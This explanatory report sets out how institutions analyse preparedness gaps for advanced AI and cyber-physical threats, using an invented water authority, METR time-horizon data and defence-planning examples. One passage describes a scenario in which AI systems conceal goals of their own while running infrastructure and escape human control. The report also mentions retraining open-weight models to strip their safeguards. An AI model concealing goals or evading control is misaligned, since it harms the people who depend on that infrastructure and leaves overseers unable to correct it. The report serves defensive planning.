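# Preparedness gap analysis for future AI and cyber-physical capabilities

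## What a preparedness gap analysis is

A preparedness gap analysis is a study of what an institution would lack if an emerging technology became mature and widely available. The institution may be a ministry, a regulator, a hospital or a utility company. Analysts assume the technology has arrived, work out what the institution would need to be able to do, and compare that with what it can do today. Most of the procedure comes from American defence planning and emergency management.

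Cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical equipment, are one natural subject for such a study. Examples include power grids, water plants, vehicles and drones. At a water plant, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a computer starts or stops a pump depending on how the reading compares with a set value. Anyone who can falsify the reading can therefore change the flow of water without going near the pump, and repairing the damage may require new machinery as well as new software.

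A preparedness gap analysis can also cover advanced AI, where the assumption that a capability is "widely available" matters a great deal. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can refuse a customer or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, the developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run it or change it. Nobody can recall the copies, and a user can retrain one to remove its safeguards. Planners who assume wide availability therefore have to assume that some users will be hostile.

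### The terms, and a water authority

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A regional water authority serves one million customers from 40 computer-controlled sites and stores enough water for 12 hours. If the control system failed at every site and nobody could run the pumps by hand, customers would begin to lose their supply after about 12 hours. The figures for this example are illustrative throughout this report.

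| Term | Meaning | At the water authority |
|---|---|---|
| Future capability | Something a technology could do if it matured, stated as a task performed under given conditions | An AI system finds and exploits a flaw in the control software with no expert guiding it |
| Capacity | An institution's ability to achieve an objective, with its people, equipment, plans and legal powers | Keeping water flowing while the control computers are out of use |
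| Requirement | The capacity an institution would need in a stated scenario, with a measure and a target | A set number of sites under manual control before the stored water runs out |
| Readiness | The capacity an institution has now, as shown by evidence | The number of sites that staff brought under manual control in a timed drill |
| Preparedness gap | The difference between requirement and readiness in a stated scenario | The sites that staff would not reach in time |

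In this vocabulary, "capability" means what a technology can do, and "capacity" means what an institution can do. American defence and emergency-management documents use "capability" for institutions, so their "capability gap" is a gap in capacity.

Capacity includes much more than equipment. Operators who know how to run a pump by hand may not be able to use that knowledge if they have no authority to disconnect the site from the control network. *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Congress, examines how each state organises, staffs and funds its emergency agency, as well as its mutual-aid agreements and insurance. States differ so much on these points that direct comparison is hard. The report also describes proposals from Congress and a presidential review council for states to take on more of the work of disaster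 response and recovery. If such a proposal became law, a state's requirement would rise while its staff and budget stayed the same, creating a gap even though no technology or hazard had changed.

A gap also exists only relative to a scenario. The water authority might cope easily with losing one site but fail badly if it lost all 40, so saying only that it "has a gap" conveys very little.

### Three questions from defence planning

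The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Capabilities-Based Assessment (CBA) User's Guide* (2009), a handbook for officers newly assigned to lead such an assessment, reduces the procedure to three questions: "What are we talking about?", "How good are we at doing it?" and "What should we do about it?"

For the first question, the team defines the problem, the scenarios and the standards for judging success. For the second, it estimates how well the forces in the current programme would do in those scenarios. For the third, it advises on which gaps need action and what form a solution might take; other people compare products in detail later. At the water authority, the team might first choose a scenario in which an AI-assisted attack disables the control software at every site. It would then estimate how many sites the staff could run by hand, and how soon. Finally, it might recommend training, spare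 parts, new legal powers, or accepting the gap.

The guide separates assessments that follow a failure from assessments of a foreseen need. After a failure, the team hardly has to decide what to study. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that when the need is only a forecast, it is still unclear what the problem is, how far it extends, and whether it is a problem at all. Studies of future technology nearly always start from a forecast, so much of the effort goes into working out what the problem is.

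The method grew out of annoyance with how the Pentagon chose its weapons. On 18 March 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, sent a memo to General Peter Pace, who chaired the council that approved military requirements. Rumsfeld wrote that the requirements system was plainly broken because it kept requiring things that nobody should require and missed things that the forces needed. In response, officials stopped using the word "requirement" and, in 2003, started a new process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. The Office of the Secretary of War ordered its abolition in 2025, in *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*.

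One founding principle of that process was to state needs as capabilities rather than equipment. In the guide's example, a request for "a more advanced fighter" becomes a need to be able to "defeat enemy air defenses". Stating the need this way explains the reason for it and lets planners compare solutions instead of choosing one in advance, since an air force might defeat air defences with stealth, long-range missiles or attacks on the radars. The water authority can likewise replace "We need better intrusion-detection software" with "We need to keep water flowing when we cannot trust the control computers". It could then consider hand-operated valves, larger tanks or a pipe to a neighbouring supplier.

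The idea predates the memo. *Homeland Security Capabilities-Based Planning* (Caudle, 2005) traces the Pentagon's formal shift to capabilities-based planning back to its 2001 defence review. Since 1962, planners had sized the forces against a few specified threats, so they planned a strong response to those threats and neglected most others. This approach also sustained existing programmes, because the official scenarios served as their specifications.

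Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a monograph written at the research organisation RAND soon after the 2001 review, gives a fuller diagnosis. It defines capabilities-based planning as planning "under uncertainty" for a wide range of circumstances, within a budget that forces choices. Davis calls the approach "nothing new". For nearly four decades the Pentagon had taken a shortcut by preparing for one or two very demanding wars and assuming that the resulting forces would handle the rest. This worked while the Soviet Union posed threats in so many places and forms that a force built against it was bound to be versatile. By the early 1990s it no longer worked, but planners kept using it, replacing the Soviet threat with two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea.

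Davis criticizes planners for fixing on one or two scenarios, not for thinking about threats, and grants that serious planning needs the concreteness of particular scenarios. Gap analysis involves the same tension. An institution needs a scenario to measure itself against, but if it uses only one, it may prepare for a single version of the future. Analysts usually address this by using several scenarios, chosen to place different demands on the institution.

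Even when needs are stated as objectives, a sponsor can bias the study. One who wants a particular aircraft, for example, can write an objective that only that aircraft meets. In 2008 the Defense Business Board, a group that advises the Pentagon, judged that the process was "elaborately designed to identify gaps in pre-decided capabilities". The studies were also slow. In the first few years, every study the requirements council commissioned took at least six months, and one took more than four years, which is a long time for a technology that changes from month to month.

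### Targets and yearly reviews in emergency management

The US Department of Homeland Security borrowed capabilities-based planning from the Pentagon. A 2003 presidential directive required the department to set a national preparedness goal with measurable priorities, and the department began using the method for this in 2004. Caudle reviewed the first results and found that the department had hired consultants to draft long documents and then asked state and local officials to react to them. Many of these officials, who held much of the information and would have to do much of the work, pushed back.

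In American emergency management, communities now analyse their preparedness gaps through two linked reviews. The first is the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). According to the *National Risk and Capability Assessment* from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a community asks which threats and hazards can affect it, what impacts they would have, and what capabilities it should therefore have. It then writes its answers as targets in standard wording. In the second, the Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR), the community assesses itself against those targets. It records which capabilities it has lost, sustained and built over the past year, and sorts its gaps under planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises.

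The purpose is partly to guide local decisions and partly to account for federal money. A 2006 law, passed after Hurricane Katrina, requires states and territories to report each year on their current and target capability levels, the remaining gaps and the cost of closing them. Cities and tribes that receive certain federal preparedness grants must also report. According to the State of Oklahoma's *Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)* page, jurisdictions set targets for 32 "core capabilities" and, since a change of method in 2018, have measured themselves directly against those targets. FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice proposing to continue the reviews unchanged, lists 256 respondents and 88,779 hours of work a year, or roughly 350 hours each.

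The targets rest on a principle that emergency managers call all-hazards planning. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina, the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff describes how FEMA brought civil defence and disaster relief together in the late 1970s. Its founders reasoned that earthquakes, floods, industrial accidents and enemy attacks all require early warning, agencies that can work together, clear messages to the public and an orderly recovery, so an institution could build those abilities once and use them many times. This is encouraging for a study of future technology, because some of the abilities needed for a new danger may already exist for old ones. The water authority's plan for handing out bottled water in a drought, for example, would also work after a cyberattack.

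The emergency-management reviews give less guidance on how far ahead to plan. Caudle found in 2005 that Homeland Security had set no planning horizons, whereas the Pentagon's joint concepts, which describe how forces might fight in future, address problems 8 to 20 years ahead. When a community lists the hazards it faces now, most of them have usually happened somewhere before. An analyst of advanced AI has to specify a danger that may have no precedent, and then compare the institution's performance with a target in the same way.

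### Forecasts, risk assessments and "AI readiness"

A gap analyst assumes that a technology has arrived and works out what follows, whereas a forecaster estimates when it will arrive or how probable it is by a certain year. Davis makes the related point that defence planners decide on requirements after considering the range of possibilities, and cannot simply deduce them from intelligence projections. Suppose one engineer at the water authority expects AI systems to attack control software unaided within two years, and another expects it in ten. They can still agree on how many sites the staff could run by hand if it happened, but they will disagree about how urgently to prepare, so the analysis still needs some estimate of timing.

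Risk assessment usually weighs the probability of an event against the harm it would do. An insurer can price flood damage because there is a long record of floods. Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, argues that preparedness becomes prominent where this kind of reasoning fails, for events whose probability nobody can calculate but whose consequences could be catastrophic. Attacks that depend on a technology still in development fit this description well. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since THIRA has "risk assessment" in its name and begins by identifying hazards, but it ends by setting out what a community should be able to do. Because preparedness analysis sets probability aside, a list of gaps doesn't show which to fund first, and a very large gap may belong to a very unlikely scenario.

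A preparedness gap analysis is most likely to be confused with an index of "AI readiness", where "readiness" has nearly the opposite sense because it refers to adopting AI. For the consultancy Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 governments on 69 indicators in the *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* to assess how far each can "harness AI to benefit the public". Earlier editions assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* includes a measure of how well central governments are prepared to use AI strategically and responsibly, and ITIF's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) examines how public servants use it in their daily work. The Oxford Insights index overlaps somewhat with preparedness gap analysis, because one of its six pillars, resilience, covers monitoring and preparing for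 new risks to national safety and security. But the index scores a country on a set of indicators, whereas a preparedness gap analysis compares an institution's performance in a stated scenario with a target. The United States ranked first in the index, for example, but that rank gives no information about whether an American water utility could run its pumps by hand.

Gaining one kind of readiness can even reduce the other. A water authority that handed pump scheduling to an AI system would score higher on a measure of adoption, but its operators would get less practice at scheduling the pumps themselves.

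## Describing the future technology precisely enough to plan for

Suppose the water authority's planners start from the forecast "Artificial general intelligence arrives by 2030". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The forecast may well be right, but the planners can't use it to work out how many staff should learn to run a pump by hand. It doesn't specify who would control such a system, whether they would be interested in water plants, or whether an attack would cost them ten dollars or ten million. A much narrower system, good only at finding software flaws, might also do the same damage years earlier.

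The UK Government Office for Science gives similar advice in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for use across government. It asks policymakers not to fixate on AGI, because the term has no precise, agreed definition and because AI could transform society well before anyone builds AGI.

### Writing a capability statement

The water authority's planners might write the capability statement below about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The figures are illustrative.

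| Part | The authority's statement |
|---|---|
| Task | AI agents disrupt the control systems at up to 40 sites within the same hour |
| Conditions | The sites have ordinary security and maintenance, and nobody inside the authority helps |
| Reliability | About half of such campaigns succeed |
| Cost | Less than one month of an engineer's pay per campaign |
| Access | Anyone who can download an open-weight model and rent computers |
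| Date range | Between 2028 and 2036 |

The date range comes from the two engineers, one of whom expected the technology in two years and the other in ten. It is wide, but planners can work with a wide range more easily than with a single year that half of them don't believe.

A change to any line would change what the authority needs. If only a few intelligence services could mount the attack, it would probably be rare, and the authority might reasonably rely on the national government for much of the defence. If anyone could mount it for a month's pay, the authority would have to expect repeated attempts, some by people with no particular reason to target it.

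The reliability line needs the most care. The planners apply "half" to the whole campaign because, if the sites run the same control software, a method that works at one will probably work at most of the others. If "half" applied to each site separately and the outcomes were independent, the chance of disrupting all 40 sites would be 0.5 to the power of 40, or about one in a trillion, and the planners could ignore the scenario.

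Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. AI systems can gain less from retrying, because they may fail the same task every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that on tasks near the limit of its ability, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a system like that, retrying would raise the share of tasks completed at least once from about half to about two-thirds, and further attempts would not help.

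The success rate that matters also depends on who is using the AI system. An attacker who loses little by failing can accept a 50% success rate, but an operator who wants the system to run a water plant's pumps needs a higher one. An AI system could therefore be good enough to attack a water plant well before it is good enough to run one. METR does not report how long a task AI agents can complete 99% of the time, because measuring that accurately would take many more tasks.

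Access needs its own line in the description because a capability reaches different users at different times. In the most extreme of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, only the US government has the leading systems at first. Close allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. Planners call the delay before many users have a capability the diffusion lag.

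### Why the plan needs a setting and an adversary

A capability statement describes only the technology. The scenario adds a place, an adversary and the adversary's aims.

After its 2001 shift to capabilities-based planning, the Pentagon tried to plan without specific scenarios. Many analysts concluded that they were no longer allowed to name enemies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recall that people working on one of the first assessments under the new process, on forcing entry into defended territory, spent a great deal of time trying not to depend on any scenario. The attempt failed, and officials went back to requiring specific threats.

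The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue in their guide that performance cannot be estimated in the abstract. Whether a force can protect a port from missiles depends on whose missiles they are, how many there are and where the port is. Without those facts, anyone can assert that a capacity exists or is missing, and nobody can prove them wrong. The guide describes large conferences where experts had to rate a torpedo's contribution to "undersea superiority" from 1 to 100. Analysts then averaged the scores and presented them to three decimal places. The guide calls most such exercises "junk science".

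The water authority could make the same mistake by asking its managers to rate the resilience of the pumps out of 100. With a scenario, it can ask a question that has an answer, such as how many sites the staff could reach before the tanks run dry if the control systems failed at all 40 sites on an icy winter night. The adversary's aims matter too. A criminal who wants a ransom may stop once someone pays, but a hostile state may strike again as soon as engineers restore the computers, and the staff would then have to run the pumps by hand for much longer.

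The Joint Chiefs of Staff also object to imaginary countries, which some analysts have used to avoid naming real ones, because planners cannot connect imaginary ones to any actual strategy. A study of future AI has to imagine the technology, which seems a good reason to keep the rest of the scenario real by using the institution's own sites, its current staff rota and groups that already attack utilities.

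### One forecast, one worst case or several scenarios

Planning for a single forecast is the simplest choice, but the forecast can soon prove wrong. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best measured figure was then about five hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were completing tasks that take a person about a working week, or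 roughly 40 hours. That is at the top of Cotra's range, with a month of the year left.

Most single forecasts used in planning will probably do worse than Cotra's, because Cotra is a specialist and gave a range. Small differences in the assumed rate also compound quickly. When METR (2026) released a new version of its tests in January, it estimated that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Faisal gives a recent figure of 3.6 months. Starting from a 40-hour week, two more years of growth would lead to tasks of about 11 working weeks at the slower rate and about two working years at the faster rate.

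Some planners instead choose a reasonable worst case, the most damaging version of an event that they still consider plausible. This suits an emergency service that has to decide how large to be. But planners go wrong when they follow an old Pentagon shortcut and assume that being ready for the worst case makes them ready for everything else. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "Maginot Line reasoning", after the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940, and complain that it seems to persist however often it is disproved. At the water authority, the worst case might be the loss of all 40 sites for two days. Staff could cope with that by working round the clock, but an attacker who disabled two sites a week for six months could still wear them out.

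Most recent work on AI therefore uses several scenarios. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes three plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short; continue at its current rate; or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The report draws on *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), written for the OECD, which has four scenarios because it separates a stall from a slowdown. The British set and that of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, each have five.

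The British officials developed their original five scenarios in 2023 from five uncertainties that seemed both important and hard to resolve, such as how capable AI would become and who would have access to it. They described two extremes for each uncertainty, which gave 32 possible combinations. They discarded those that were internally inconsistent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 update adds a sixth uncertainty, the effect on jobs, and groups its five new scenarios under slowed, continued and accelerated progress.

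No source gives a correct number of scenarios. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had more than 100 approved scenarios and suggested using at least four, one for each kind of threat in the defence strategy of the time. They wanted the sample to cover different conditions and be small enough to analyse.

A set of scenarios that varied only the speed of AI progress would miss other differences that affect the water authority's risk. In "Open Frontier", one of the Government Office for Science's two slow scenarios, freely available models nearly catch up with the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders. In "Transformation Economy", AI advances much further, but open-weight models trail the leaders by about 18 months and the systems are generally safe. The authority might well be in more danger in the slower world. When Britain's health department adapted the scenarios, it took advanced AI as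 given and kept only the three with continued or accelerated progress. That may make sense for planning health care, but a utility that did the same would drop Open Frontier.

The authority could instead keep one scenario from each path: Open Frontier for slow progress, Transformation Economy for continued progress, and Take-Off for accelerated progress. In Take-Off, AI systems conceal goals of their own while running critical infrastructure, so the adversary might be the authority's own pump-scheduling software. This would be loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. The British officials attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so the authority cannot use them to decide which of the three to prepare for first.

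### Starting from the technology

Most assessments start with a problem and look for ways to solve it, so planners can miss a technology that changes the problem itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give British air defence as an example.

In the late 1930s British observers could detect attacking aircraft from only about 10 miles away, which did not give fighters enough time to intercept them. The British responded by building radar, which found aircraft much further away and in any weather. A typical gap analysis would not have led to radar, because it would have focused on expanding or improving the existing methods of detection. The list might have included brighter searchlights, better barrage balloons, many more spotters and perhaps another huge concrete mirror like the one on Romney Marsh, which gathered the sound of approaching engines.

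The radar sets were primitive. Many authors think the real innovation was the "Filter Room", a single centre that received every radar station's reports, where staff combined them into one picture of the sky and directed the response. So a gap analyst who learns of a new technology still has to work out how people would organise themselves around it.

For such cases, the Joint Chiefs of Staff propose an "opportunity-based" assessment. The team first describes what the new technology can do and writes a concept of how someone would use it. It then picks scenarios in the ordinary way and runs each one twice, once with existing methods and once with the new concept. This shows where the technology helps and where it makes no difference. The guide treats both findings as equally important, because reporting only the successes would amount to promoting the technology. The Joint Chiefs of Staff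 say they had no real assessment of this kind to describe, and their worked example is an imaginary recording device that travels up to 90 days back in time.

A hostile use of a technology can go through the same steps. If the water authority started from its known problems, it would look at past breakdowns, most of which affected one site, and might ask for a faster repair crew. Starting instead from AI agents that can work on many sites in parallel, it would see that 40 sites could fail together and that a crew sized for one breakdown would hardly help. The authority should also test the defensive use, in which AI agents search the control software for flaws before an attacker finds them. This would help in scenarios where the authority had time to repair the flaws, but would be of little use once staff could no longer trust any of the computers.

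### Signs that the technology is maturing

Because the date range is a guess, planners also need measurable signs that would lead them to revise it. They should choose signs close to the task in the statement and agree beforehand on what measurement would make them act, so that they don't repeat the same argument after each new result.

The best-known measure is the one that Cotra tried to forecast. METR gives AI agents a collection of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them so that it knows how long each one takes a person. For every AI model it fits a curve of the form

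p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

where t is the time a person needs and p is the chance that the AI succeeds. The values a and b come from the model's results. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which p equals one half, which happens when log t = a/b. It measures how hard a task the AI can do. It does not measure how long the AI can work unattended, though people often read it that way.

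According to the Government Office for Science, that measure rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It has since reached the working week that Faisal reports. Such figures depend heavily on the success rate. Also in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of only about half an hour.

The measure has several weaknesses for planning. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier work. The human times are also closer to those of a new contractor than of someone who knows the system. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest, and by May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In a March review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that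 leaving out the publicly available tasks cut one leading model's horizon by 40%. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

Equal multiples of a time horizon do not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. None of this casts much doubt on the upward trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, report that these capabilities are improving fast and that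 the improvement is getting harder to measure.

A narrower version of the measure matters more to a utility. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), national AI safety and security institutes found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with an estimate of every eight months a few months earlier. The Forum adds that measured ability keeps rising with the computing power an evaluator can afford, so a poorly funded tester will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

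The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score, which makes it convenient for following the general trend but poor for judging a particular task. GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores and shows that Astra led because of mathematics. On software engineering, which is much closer to what the water authority has to worry about, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

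Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. For the water authority's purposes, this doesn't mean the technology is still immature, because an attacker can succeed with results that work only some of the time.

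These measures also leave out cost and access, which two lines of the authority's statement cover. The planners would have to track those separately, for example by recording what it costs to complete a published cyber test and how many months open-weight models take to match the best closed one.

### When the technology moves faster than the study

Even the quickest of the Pentagon's early assessments took at least six months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete more than triples in that time. People who measure AI also struggle to keep up with it. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and reported the next month that the new set was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it (METR, 2026). The British government made its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026.

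Working faster helps up to a point. The Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly recommend a "quick look", in which a small team does a rough version of the whole assessment first to get a provisional answer early. They also describe assessments completed in 30 to 60 days, but these depend heavily on earlier work by others.

Keeping disputed figures from holding up the rest of the study probably helps more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complain that too many defence studies get stuck negotiating one number for a weapon's performance, and advise running the analysis with the highest and lowest credible values to see whether the answer changes. If the water authority's planners cannot agree whether an AI-run campaign would succeed 30% or 70% of the time, they can note the disagreement and move on, because a successful campaign would leave the staff with the same 40 sites to run by hand. If a cheaper open-weight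 model appears in the spring, they can rewrite the statement's cost, access and date lines and keep the results of the manual-control drill.

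## Working out what institutions would need

A drill can show how many sites the water authority's staff can run by hand, but the authority also has to know how many would be enough. Planners work that out from the scenario by asking what the institution would be trying to achieve, which tasks would achieve it and in what order, how to measure each task, and what result to aim for. The answer should be a specific quantity, such as a number of trained operators, with reasoning that whoever pays for them can check.

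### From the scenario to an objective

American defence analysts call this way of working "strategy to task". The Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrate it with a regional war. The objective is to win the war, which may require winning a battle on land. That may require sending ground troops. Those troops have to come ashore at a port, where enemy aircraft and missiles could hit them, so someone must be able to protect the port.

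Writing out the reasons for a need also shows when it would disappear. If allied troops fought the land battle instead, nobody would have to protect American troops at the port. A requirement therefore depends on the plan of action as well as the scenario. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider removing a need as much a solution as meeting it.

The water authority aims to keep its customers supplied, and currently plans to do so by running the pumps by hand. A pipe from a neighbouring supplier might make most of that work unnecessary, unless the neighbour uses the same control software and is under attack too.

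Planners can learn the existing plan from the people who would carry it out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise asking them which units they would use, how long they would take, what has to happen first and what help they would expect from others. The Joint Chiefs recommend this even for studies that look 10 to 20 years ahead, because operational commands usually have a plan for something similar but don't like to speculate about future forces. At the authority, planners would ask the shift supervisors.

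### The tasks in order

For an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, five tasks cover most of the response.

| Task | At the water authority | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that the levels on the screens differ from the levels in the tanks | Time from the first false reading to the alarm |
| Understand | Work out that a single attack has hit many sites | Time from the alarm to a list of the sites that have lost control |
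| Decide | Order manual operation and authorise staff to disconnect the sites | Time from the list to the order |
| Contain | Disconnect the sites so that the attack cannot spread or resume | Time from the order to the last disconnection |
| Restore | Run the pumps by hand, then rebuild the control system | Sites under manual control before the stored water runs out |

Every step before manual operation has to fit into the same 12 hours, because the tanks begin to drain when the pumps stop, even if no one has noticed. If staff took four hours to realise that the readings were false and two more to find a manager with the authority to disconnect the sites, they would have six hours left to reach all 40, rather than the 12 that a planner would assume from timing only the journeys.

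Some of the tasks can overlap. In one of the Pentagon's studies, about a raid to capture people from an enemy camp, forces could start moving before anyone fully understood the target, but the attack had to wait. The water authority could likewise send crews to wait at the gates at the first alarm, though it would have to pay some overtime if the alarm was false.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also recommend drawing up a sequence of the enemy's likely actions. In their example, enemy leaders who are warned of an attack drive from their offices to a hiding place or a bunker, and move again if a second warning reaches them there. AI agents might react just as quickly to the first sign of a defence. If the authority disconnected its sites one at a time, the agents could respond by doing as much damage as possible at the rest, so disconnecting all 40 together would probably be safer. The duty manager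 could give that order at once if the authority had already set an escalation threshold, such as false readings at more than one site.

A short list of tasks is usually enough. The team studying raids used 10 and a team studying bases at sea used 20, while several others lost sight of their objectives in huge tables. The guide allows a team to leave out a task if it doesn't apply, if another study already covers it, or if there is ample evidence that it would succeed. Choosing tasks by committee vote is riskier, because people tend to vote for what they already do. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, no group predicted that defeating improvised bombs after the main fighting would be a critical task. The water authority could easily overlook the need to check whether the attacker still has access in the weeks after the computers come back.

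Organisations that respond together may also use different names for the same step. The American armed services each had their own version of the sequence for shooting down a missile, and a study team had to merge them before it could compare the services' plans. A utility, a police force and a national cyber agency would probably also have to merge their sequences before comparing plans.

### Measures and thresholds

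A good measure is closely tied to the objective. The official concept for bases at sea listed attributes such as size, capacity and ability to survive an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that nothing on the list measured whether the base would help to win the fight, and that in some situations the base might make no difference. The water authority would make the same mistake if it measured its preparedness by counting the cyber-security courses its staff had attended.

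Planners also have to decide what result is good enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a standard that requires troops to set up communications within 72 hours. "Why 72?" they ask. "Do we lose the battle if we are an hour late?" A single pass mark hides the fact that a slightly worse result is, in most cases, only slightly less useful.

They prefer a value function, a curve that rates the worth of each possible result from 0 to 100. Their example plots value against the number of people a force expects to lose. Planners can still add a cut-off, such as rejecting any plan with expected losses above 1,000. Putting several measures on the same scale also lets planners compare conflicting aims, such as wanting a base at sea to be both small and able to handle a lot of cargo.

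Value functions and the torpedo ratings that the same guide dismisses as junk science both use scores out of 100, but the experts who rated the torpedo were guessing at its performance. With a value function, analysts estimate the losses separately, and someone uses judgement only to decide how bad a given loss would be. People can still dispute that judgement, but they can at least see what they are disagreeing about.

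If senior officials insist on single numbers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest giving them three:

- the minimum for the mission to succeed;
- the level at which the measure stops being a critical part of the plan;
- the level above which further improvement adds nothing useful, which they call the "gold-plating threshold".

The authority's minimum standard is to have all 40 sites under manual control within 12 hours, a figure it can defend because it is based on the size of the tanks. The second level would be a few hours faster, so that a spare crew could take over if one got stuck in the snow. Paying for a response faster than an hour or two would be wasteful, because the tanks would still be nearly full. The 12-hour limit isn't an exact cutoff, since a crew that arrives in the thirteenth hour leaves some customers without water briefly, though this matters more if the site supplies a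 hospital.

### Eight helicopters in Iran

The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the American attempt to rescue hostages from Tehran in April 1980 to show how a weak step in the sequence can decide the outcome. The White House wanted the best possible chance of success, protection for the hostages' lives, secrecy, a small force, little collateral damage and no foreign troops. Under the plan, eight minesweeping helicopters would fly from an aircraft carrier to a desert landing site known as Desert One, and at least six had to get there for the rescue to continue. A later estimate based on the helicopters' reliability put the chance of that at about 0.65.

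The guide doesn't give the reliability of a single helicopter, but it is possible to work backwards. If each helicopter arrives with probability r, and one failure does not make another more likely, then with n helicopters

P(at least 6 arrive) = Σ C(n, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(n − k), summed from k = 6 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k helicopters from n. For n = 8, a result of 0.65 implies that r was about 0.74. With r fixed at 0.74, the chance depends on the number sent as follows.

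| Helicopters sent | Chance that at least six arrive |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 11 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.98 |

The numbers give a value function. A ninth helicopter raises the chance by about 16 percentage points and a twelfth by only 2, so the gold-plating threshold is probably around 11 or 12. Better maintenance could have had the same effect as more aircraft, since eight helicopters with a reliability of 0.86 would also have given a chance of about 0.91. Sending more would have conflicted with the wish for a small force, but the calculation at least shows how much keeping the force small reduced the chance.

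Even if the chance of getting past the first stage had been 0.96, the chance of the whole mission succeeding would have been lower, because the rescuers still had to reach the embassy undetected, win the fight and leave with the hostages.

Assuming that the helicopters would fail independently was also too optimistic. They flew into the same dust clouds, which made one crew turn back. When one cause can stop several aircraft, spares help less than the table suggests. Likewise, backup sites would help the water authority less if they ran the same control software.

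Six helicopters reached Desert One, but one arrived with a hydraulic failure and could not safely go on, so the commanders called off the mission. That stage had succeeded by the estimate's measure, "at least six arrive", but the mission needed six that could still fly. The authority's target should likewise count sites where pumps are running rather than crews that have arrived.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff conclude that an assessment of this plan would have revealed a need for reliable long-range transport from ships. It might also have revealed the lack of joint training and of a full rehearsal. They add that securing a base on land instead would have made the carrier's helicopters unnecessary.

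### How American communities word their targets

Emergency managers in the United States write targets by filling in the blanks in standard sentences. A template from FEMA (2020) begins "Within every (#) (time)" and continues with a commitment to update the emergency plans of a number of organisations across a number of jurisdictions. The Central Texas Council of Governments, an association of local governments, filled in five years, 45 organisations and seven jurisdictions in its *2025 Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)* (2025). FEMA uses the same wording in its national assessment, which makes it easier to compare local and national targets.

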